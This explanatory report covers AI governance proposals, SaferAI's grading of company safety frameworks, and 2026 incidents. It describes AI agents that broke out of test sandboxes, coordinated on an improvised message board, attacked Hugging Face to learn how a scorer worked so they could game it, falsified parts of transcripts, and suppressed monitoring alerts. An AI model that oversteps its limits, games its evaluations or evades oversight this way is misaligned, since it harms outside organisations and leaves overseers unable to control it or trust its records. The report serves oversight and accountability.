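The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to cause human extinction. It has described four directions that governments could take. In the first, they build the means to shut down dangerous AI work worldwide and then agree to halt it. In the second, the United States races to build advanced AI in a national project and uses it to control everyone else's development. In the third, governments regulate lightly and leave most decisions to companies. In the fourth, states hold one another back by threatening sabotage. MIRI favors the first and has drafted an agreement for it. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder, conditional treaty in 2025.

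| Arrangement | What triggers a stop | Verification | Enforcement | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement to halt | Nothing further: limits apply from the start | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence, whistleblowers | Trade penalties, then sabotage or force as a last resort | States would give up large benefits, and small-scale research is hard to detect |
| Conditional treaty | Auditors find an unacceptable risk | Audits of models, security and company governance | National AI safety institutes can order a pause | Clear evidence may come too late |
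| US national project | American officials decide to stop | Internal checks, and spying on rivals | Government control of the project | Rivals may race or attack, and a failed project has no outside check |
| Light regulation | A company or domestic regulator decides to stop | Mostly company disclosures | Domestic law | It leaves the collective action problem in place |
| Threat of sabotage | A state believes that a rival is close to a decisive lead | Espionage | Cyberattacks or strikes on data centers | A misreading could start a war |

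The agreement MIRI proposes would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the one at which European law presumes systemic risk. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and inspectors would monitor its use. The cluster limit would help enforce the ban. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a hidden cluster of 16, working at 40% efficiency, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The ban could therefore still work if inspectors missed an occasional cluster. It would not work if they missed a hundred and someone could link them efficiently, because together those clusters would reach the limit in about 18 days.

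Better algorithms would weaken the limits over time. If they improve threefold each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after three years what once took 27 times as many. MIRI would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is technically the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors can count chips but can't see what a small group of researchers is thinking about. MIRI admits that the agreement would also mean forgoing useful AI, creating some openings for authoritarian power, giving up the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and hurting financial markets. It accepts these drawbacks because it thinks continuing the race is more dangerous.

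The conditional treaty would let developers continue until someone finds a reason to stop them. Above a set amount of computing power, they would need to pass audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable. Governments could accept this more easily, because they would lose nothing unless the auditors found a serious danger. But the auditors would have to prove the danger, which would be hard in the gray zone that Karnofsky describes. Under MIRI's agreement, the halt would continue as long as there was doubt. A compromise would require developers to show that a model is safe before they pass each new level of computing power, and would treat an inconclusive audit as a failure.

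Both plans depend on governments that currently don't want them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The accord that Trump and the companies signed a year later left the companies to police themselves. Either plan would probably fail if the United States refused to join, since China has little reason to accept inspections if American companies aren't inspected. Amodei's approach has a similar difficulty, because he wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. These aims are compatible, but Chinese officials may suspect that the safety coordination is meant to support the chip restrictions.

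Amodei welcomes one small step by the governments, the White House's plan for a channel through which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. The channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit anyone's AI training. Governments may also find it easier to agree on the means of carrying out a halt than on the halt itself, because they can require chip makers to record where their chips go, and can train inspectors, without committing to a halt. That work would take time, and if it starts only after a disaster has changed governments' minds, they may be unable to locate the chips they have agreed to switch off.

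## Grading a written framework

Until states agree on limits, an AI company's written framework remains the main public record of what it has promised. Outsiders grade these frameworks to see how much each company has committed to. Grading can show whether a promise is precise enough to check, but not whether the company will keep it.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has produced one of the most detailed sets of grades. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they derived from the four-part scheme of Campos and colleagues. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion, for example, is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, in words if not in numbers.

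A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgment, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for excellent treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. The steps are smaller at the ends partly because graders need to distinguish no mention from a passing one. Wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations, so anyone can dispute a score.

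The criteria carry different weights, but each of the four dimensions counts for a quarter of the total.

| Company | Risk identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
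| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring peer on each criterion. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, placed third. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company that drafts its framework with help from the graders will know what they look for, though this doesn't prove favoritism.

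The largest gap between the median and the best practice is in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow risk officers, board committees and internal audits from banking or aviation, but mostly haven't. In risk analysis, even the best practices add up to only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods. A low governance score is therefore harder to excuse than a low risk analysis score.

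### What the frameworks leave out

No company promised a process for discovering kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on this, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI's first framework had included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but OpenAI later dropped the workstream.

Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance. Some defined the harm they wanted to prevent. OpenAI, for instance, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept, so a reader can't tell whether a 1% yearly chance would be too high. The companies also set no measurable standard for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

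The median score for loss of control was 6%. Stelling and colleagues looked for safeguards but found research plans. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to its most worrying level of misalignment. That may be an honest description of the science, but it doesn't let outsiders judge whether the company will be ready in time.

Independent oversight was also rare. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI have since made with evaluators partly fill this gap, but a company can end an agreement with less public notice than it can change a published policy.

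Companies also left themselves discretion over the most important decisions, such as whether to halt development. The best score for commitments to halt was 50%, which four companies shared. One of them, xAI, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

### Grading one clause

A reader can grade a clause by asking five questions. What triggers it? What will the company then do? Who decides? By when? Whom will the company tell? Take an invented example:

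> We may consider pausing if risk is severe.

Here is a version that would earn more, again with invented figures:

> If a model correctly answers at least 40% of the questions on our published biology test, or its score is too close to 40% to be sure, the chief risk officer will stop its training and all use of it within 24 hours. Training and use will resume only when outside testers find that our safeguards block at least 95% of attacks and the board's safety committee approves. We will notify the regulator of any stop within 72 hours and publish our reasons within 30 days.

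The table grades both on SaferAI's scale, though the five questions are simpler than its criteria.

| Question | Original clause | Score | Rewritten clause | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Severe" has no definition | 10% | A named test, a number and a rule for doubtful results, but only one danger | 75% |
| Action | Mentions a pause, but promises only to think about it, if that | 10% | Stops training and use, and states what would end the stop | 90% |
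| Decision-maker | "We" | 0% | One officer stops the work, and a board committee can restart it | 90% |
| Deadline | None | 0% | 24 hours | 90% |
| Disclosure | None | 0% | Regulator and public, by fixed dates, though the company chooses how much to explain | 75% |
| Average | | 4% | | 84% |

Another grader might give the original trigger 25%, which would raise the average only to 7%. Changing "may" to "will" would help almost as little, because a company that promises to consider a pause can consider it briefly and carry on. The most useful single improvement is probably a clear trigger, because it would at least let outsiders tell when the company should have acted.

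A high score still doesn't make the rewritten clause safe. The biology test might not require real skill, or 40% might be far above the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. To judge the 40% threshold, a grader needs the company's account of how the model could cause harm and how much risk the safeguards remove.

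### Computing a peer ceiling

SaferAI calls its 54% figure the peer ceiling. To compute it, the graders take the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, then combine those scores using the usual weights. The next table shows this calculation for two companies and three of the governance criteria. The scores are real, but the example weights the criteria equally for simplicity.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Higher score |
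|---|---|---|---|
| Committee that advises on risk decisions | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Outside audit | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Oversight body in addition to the board | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Average | 53% | 47% | 80% |

OpenAI gets most of its marks for its Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic gets many of its marks for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company with both bodies and Anthropic's audit commitment would score 80%, well above either company's score.

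The peer ceiling is a good answer to a company that calls stronger commitments impractical, since some competitor has already put each of them in writing. But written commitments are easier for some companies to make than for others. A company whose models are far from dangerous gives up little by promising to halt dangerous ones. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from outside the five developers that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities. Adding companies can also raise the ceiling but never lower it, and because the ceiling uses the highest mark on each criterion, it tends to pick up any marks that were too generous.

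### Comparing one version with the next

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. The revisions weakened several commitments, and the companies gave no clear justification.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing | Committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards | May give such teams unredacted versions of its publications |
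| xAI: warning law enforcement | Committed to notify immediately | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind: threshold for automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases | Would update them through red teaming and revised threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
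| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

Anyone can compare two versions of a framework by marking each "will" that became "may", each number that disappeared and each body that is no longer named. Such changes don't prove that a company is behaving worse, because it might have improved its internal procedures while simplifying the public text, or learned that an old threshold made no sense. A published list of changes with reasons would help readers tell these cases apart. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its 2026 rewrite at length.

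### Grades after Anthropic's rewrite

SaferAI's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and doesn't apply to version 3.0 or later versions. On SaferAI's criteria, version 3.0 would probably lose marks for dropping the promise to pause and for planning less far ahead. The old policy set out tiers of safeguards for two levels beyond the models' current abilities, but Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 covers only the next level, because Anthropic now considers longer-range specifications "overly rigid". Version 3.0 might gain marks for its Risk Reports and the outside reviews of some of them.

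The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a later set of grades, published in July with evidence up to June 3. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies and had seven experts grade them. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and whistleblowing. For the frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel did the grading. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

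| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Index grade for safety framework, 2026 | Index grade overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | Not graded | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The last four companies had not published a framework. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still got a D-, partly because they had safety teams and had signed relevant commitments. xAI, which had a framework, scored only one step higher. SaferAI's scores are therefore more useful for judging the documents alone. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

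The index's reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, but one wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

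Small changes in grade between editions of the index can reflect changes in how the institute grades. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but the institute had also added two indicators on current harms and a new panelist, so the fall doesn't show that OpenAI's framework got worse.

### Methods that don't produce a percentage

*A grading rubric for AI safety frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but doesn't apply them to any company. Broad criteria such as robustness suit an expert panel, which can recognize a weak framework even if it meets every item on a checklist. They are less useful to a company that wants to know what to fix because, as Stelling and colleagues object, they don't specify which practices would earn a better grade.

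METR surveyed what the frameworks have in common but did not score them. Its list of nine elements includes how often a company tests its models, who oversees compliance and how the company revises its policy. Someone drafting a framework can use the list to check for missing parts. The list is less useful for choosing between two frameworks that have all nine elements, since one might promise yearly outside audits and the other an occasional internal discussion.

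Coggins and colleagues analyzed what OpenAI's 2025 framework requires, permits and leaves open. Some passages that Stelling and colleagues quote show why this is useful. OpenAI *must* halt further development at its Critical level if safeguards are inadequate. Its leaders *may* make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. The framework *leaves open* which of its "potential safeguards" the company will use for a model at the High level. An average score would combine these provisions, even though letting leaders decide without the advisory group could undo much of the protection the group provides. This kind of analysis is most useful to lawyers, regulators and employees who need to know what a company could do without breaking its commitments.

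### How far to trust the grades

A framework's score may have little to do with the company's conduct. xAI earned 75% for its commitment to publish information about risk, in a framework dated August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public account of a model's abilities and tests, although it had already promised to share evaluation results. A careful company can also score badly because its framework is thin. The Future of Life Institute's index covers some conduct, but the institute can't independently verify what companies report about themselves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

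Grading a document serves a different purpose from inspecting a company. Regulators and employees need a clear promise before they can show that a company broke it, and California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. A poor framework makes such a case harder to bring, which is a problem even if the company is currently behaving well.

Weights are also a matter of judgment. With four equal dimensions, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point. If risk analysis and evaluation counted double, their scores would be

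Anthropic: (26 + 2 × 21 + 41 + 49) / 5 = 31.6%

OpenAI: (32 + 2 × 28 + 38 + 35) / 5 = 32.2%

and OpenAI would lead. No set of weights for the four dimensions could put Cohere ahead of either company, because it scored lower on all of them. Large differences in the ranking are therefore fairly secure, but a reader should ignore a gap of a point or two. SaferAI's published reasons let people try their own weights. The index offers less help here, since the institute keeps each expert's individual grades confidential.

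A possible objection to borrowing criteria from nuclear power and aviation is that AI developers have no comparable failure records. Stelling and colleagues accept that their standard is aspirational and that good AI risk management may need practices nobody has invented. The objection is strongest for criteria that ask for probabilities. It barely applies to internal audit or a named risk officer, because a company can appoint someone to check its decisions without predicting what its next model can do.

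The hardest objection is that if graders reward precise promises, a company can raise its score by promising something it won't do, then drop the promise when it becomes burdensome. A company that openly admits its limits would score worse, although Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic admit its limits.

But precise promises can change what a company does before anyone tests whether it would keep them in all circumstances. Anthropic's old policy required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and the company says that these proved feasible and that it put them into use in May 2025. A precise promise is also harder to abandon quietly. Anthropic could have stopped considering a pause "as appropriate" without anyone noticing, but when it dropped its commitment to pause, critics could quote the old wording and the company had to explain itself.

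Graders could reduce the incentive to overpromise by scoring how hard a promise is to withdraw. A company might earn 0% if its executives can delete a commitment overnight, and 75% if they need a board vote, six months' notice and a published explanation. To earn the 75%, it would also have to keep applying the old rule to any model already in training, so that it couldn't remove a threshold just as a model was about to cross it.

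## Checking frameworks against the incidents of 2026

A grade measures what a company has put in writing. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got out of their developers' control during training and testing, so outsiders can now compare some of those promises with what happened. For each incident, they can ask which safeguard should have prevented it, who should have noticed it, who could have stopped it, and how soon the company told the people affected.

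### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit flaws in software. To see their full ability, it ran them without the filters that keep customers from using its models for attacks, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release and had trained to be persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

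Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, examined the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The table combines the researchers' findings with OpenAI's timeline.

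| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training runs leave one another notes in a shared software service, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this |
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the service |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | The service fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover the compromise, rebuild the service and resume the cyber tests |
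| July 8–9 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. Some break out of their sandboxes |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. The two companies realize that they are investigating the same attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

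According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Early accounts had described them as looking for the test's answers, but within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to generate the code that counted as proof of success. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the code, though as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check.

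Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. So nobody had to give the agents a hostile goal, because broken tasks and a habit of not giving up were enough.

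Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, but the only customer content they accessed was a set of ExploitGym solutions. The company found no sign that they had tampered with public models, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. So the damage was limited, though Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

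### Where the safeguards failed

Prevention depended almost entirely on isolation, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required little more. Only models rated Critical needed safeguards during development, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Mowshowitz argued in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that the company had to treat the research model as Critical after the attack. That may be right, but a rating made after the attack would not have contained the model. A company runs a capability test because it doesn't yet know how dangerous the model is, so it has to choose precautions before it finds out. It would be safer to treat a model as having crossed the next threshold while testing whether it has.

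Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that such a test belongs in an environment with no internet connection. OpenAI had given the agents a shared internal service so that they could install software, and they got out through it.

Detection worked better than the first reports suggested. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the research model's reasoning, and The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters account that evaluations ran on a system nobody monitored by default. But an ordinary security tool raised an alert two weeks before the breach, and responders correctly traced it to agents using the service as a message board. They then let the run continue. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken over the service, but restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI says the significance of the message board wasn't apparent to the leaders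 responsible for incident response.

The weakest part was therefore the authority to stop. The decision fell to on-call staff, and OpenAI has since said that it needs clearer triggers for escalation and clearer rules about who may halt a run. Stopping took time even after July 20: OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model's family by July 23, but it then found another copy still running and shut that down on July 29. A framework that commits a company to halting a model should also require it to know where every copy is.

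OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach within about a day of learning of it, but about nine days had passed between the start of the breach and the discovery that its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Meanwhile, Hugging Face had gone to the police about an attacker it couldn't identify. A legal reporting deadline that starts on discovery does little good if the company discovers the incident late.

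The outside inquiry doesn't settle why staff let the June run continue. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to 13. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside their scope. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in the drafting. Their findings about the agents they investigated are still strong evidence, because they saw the raw reasoning. OpenAI itself is still the main source on its management's decisions.

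METR has since asked for deeper investigations of such incidents, in which investigators could interview staff and rerun the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through the monitoring it installed after the attack. Business Today reports that in the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them if someone had acted on the alert.

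A replay of a known event is weaker evidence than a fresh test, because the people who built the new monitors already knew what these agents had done and could design for it. The agents had also written openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, which made them easy to catch. A later model may not be so open. There is also some doubt about whether the records are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see.

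The replay also leaves out the staff, who had a valid alert on June 27 and didn't stop the run. A single replay doesn't show how many false alarms the system raises on an ordinary day, and people who get too many will start to ignore them. The 30-minute figure also depends on which event counts as the start of the escape. OpenAI seems to count from the sandbox escapes of July 9, but its own timeline shows agents reaching the internet just after midnight on July 8, about three days before the breach.

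Even a fresh test says little if there is only one. Suppose a monitor catches every one of n independent escapes. At 95% confidence, the lowest detection rate p consistent with that record satisfies

pⁿ = 0.05.

If a monitor catches the only escape it is tested on, the developer can be 95% confident only that its catch rate is at least 5%. Ten catches in a row would raise that minimum to 74%, and the developer would need 59 in a row to show a rate of about 95%. The escapes would have to differ from one another, and a team that hadn't built the monitor would have to devise them.

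On September 20, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the incident within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. This is better evidence than the replay because nobody had prepared the monitor for this escape. But it is only one case, and the record would not include an escape that every monitor missed.

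OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. It set teams of agents to attack its research environments, and they found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that take more effort. On October 22 METR and Redwood reported that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

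Training resumed on October 1 without live internet access, and the public learned of it on October 23. Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई ने फिर शुरू की अपने मॉडल की ट्रेनिंग* adds that large-scale attacks by OpenAI's own agents are now part of the safety cases used to decide whether training may continue. That is an improvement, but outsiders had no chance to question the evidence before training restarted.

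### Incidents with thinner records

Anthropic had a similar failure. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The test setup should have prevented the harm here too, and the public learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened. Anthropic's published thresholds were of little help because it keeps cyber results outside its policy's evaluations. Disclosures of this kind led it to raise its estimate of misalignment risk in August.

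Even less is documented about Australia. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If so, this happened before the July attack on Hugging Face, and Australian officials would want to know when OpenAI first noticed and how soon it told them. OpenAI began a review only because of the July attack, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents. Most of those organizations presumably had not known about it.

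### What made OpenAI hold back

After July, OpenAI made several decisions to slow down, to its own disadvantage. A framework deserves credit for these decisions only if its written rules contributed to them, so the table separates the role of those rules from that of judgment and outside pressure.

| Decision | Written threshold | Judgment | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: pauses some work on GPT-6 Astra and about two weeks of reinforcement learning, and holds back its largest run | Astra might be Critical, which calls for safeguards during development | OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra was Critical | The attack was public, and 15 states demanded answers |
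| September: halts training of its most capable models for 11 days | No published capability threshold required it | OpenAI decided that its defenses needed work | Reports had appeared about agents overstepping on US government sites |
| September: shelves the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The 2025 framework had no level for loss of control | Internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Two months of scrutiny, with no direct evidence that it decided the matter |

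The August case is the best evidence that a threshold can work. Constantin reports that OpenAI changed its rules because of the breach and the finding that Astra might be Critical. The finding gave the company a reason to stop before anyone had proved the danger, which is what a threshold is for. But it came weeks after the breach, and it's impossible to say how readily OpenAI would have reached it without the breach and the outside pressure that summer. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces the 15-state coalition that was part of that pressure.

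Accounts differ over the cause of the September halt. OpenAI points to the escape on September 20. The Insider describes the halt as coming amid a growing number of reports of agents getting out of control, including agents that exceeded their tasks on federal websites and found developers' access keys on one of them. Both may have contributed.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks like good judgment (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal). A model that goes beyond its permissions is dangerous even if it can't help anyone build a weapon. But a different chief executive, or the same one with a rival about to launch, could have released the model to vetted customers after seeing the same test results. OpenAI could make the decision easier to repeat by writing down a rule, for example one that bars release if a model exceeds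 its permissions in more than a set share of test runs.

### California's suit

On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions from his office about other incidents.

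According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. In an Associated Press account carried by Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

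OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to target one company for a problem all the major AI developers have found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

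OpenAI's own timeline partly supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable, since staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over a shared service by July 5. OpenAI can argue in its defense that the agents got out in July through a flaw nobody had known about, and that it was running the tests to make its models safer. Similar failures at other companies don't excuse this one, but they could matter if a judge asks what a careful developer would have done.

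Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. Neither was written for AI. SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, seems the more obvious choice. To meet its legal duties, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, the month agents began leaving one another notes. The framework covers loss of control. Bonta may have chosen the older laws because the framework's commitments were too limited for a clear breach, or because those laws allow broader remedies.

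The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents and held both named OpenAI entities liable, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for the company. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order could matter more than either payment. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that the suit would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. If the case goes ahead, lawyers may also be able to question the staff who let the June run continue, which METR and Redwood had no mandate to investigate.

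### Evidence on kept promises

Much of the earlier evidence on whether companies keep voluntary commitments comes from the companies themselves. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported progress on promises it had made at earlier summits and pointed to its Preparedness Framework. This shows that OpenAI kept its promise to publish a framework, but it is poor evidence that staff followed it. The events of June 2026 suggest that the framework had little influence on the decision that mattered most.

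Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy is more informative because the company admitted to procedural lapses. Companies have an incentive to hide such lapses, so an admission deserves more trust than a claim of success. Outside graders can't identify undisclosed lapses from public documents.

Incidents allow a better check because they produce dates. After the July attack, OpenAI promised to monitor all frontier reinforcement learning and aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. In September the alert came within 15 minutes, ahead of that target, and a person looked at it almost at once. OpenAI had also promised in August to harden its research environments, but training resumed before that work was finished, and in September its own agents could still break out of them.

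A regulator could repeat this exercise for every company by listing the company's dated promises and checking each one against the next incident. The regulator would have to include incidents that safeguards stopped, or every company would look worse than it is.

### From incidents to existential risk

The July attack makes some parts of the route to catastrophe less speculative. Agents pursued an aim their developer never intended, acted on systems outside the company, and continued for days before anyone stopped them. These events are examples of the hazardous process and its real-world effects in Sienicki and Sienicki's seven steps, and they show how intervention can come too late. The damage didn't cascade through essential services, and the attack provides no evidence about whether a society could recover from a collapse.

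The incident also only partly supports the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, and this system did fail in a test before any customer used it. But it harmed another company during that test, so keeping the model off the market did not prevent harm.

None of this yields a probability of existential catastrophe. Suppose that the 80 losses of control in the complaint were independent and equally dangerous. None led to a catastrophe. At 95% confidence, that record would rule out only a chance above about 3.7% per incident, since

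(1 − 0.037)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The record is consistent with a zero chance of catastrophe per incident, but also with a 3.7% chance, which would make a catastrophe about 95% likely over another 80 incidents. The incidents also weren't equally dangerous, and the next ones will involve more capable models. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. That judgment is about where AI is heading, so the count of past incidents can't confirm or refute it.

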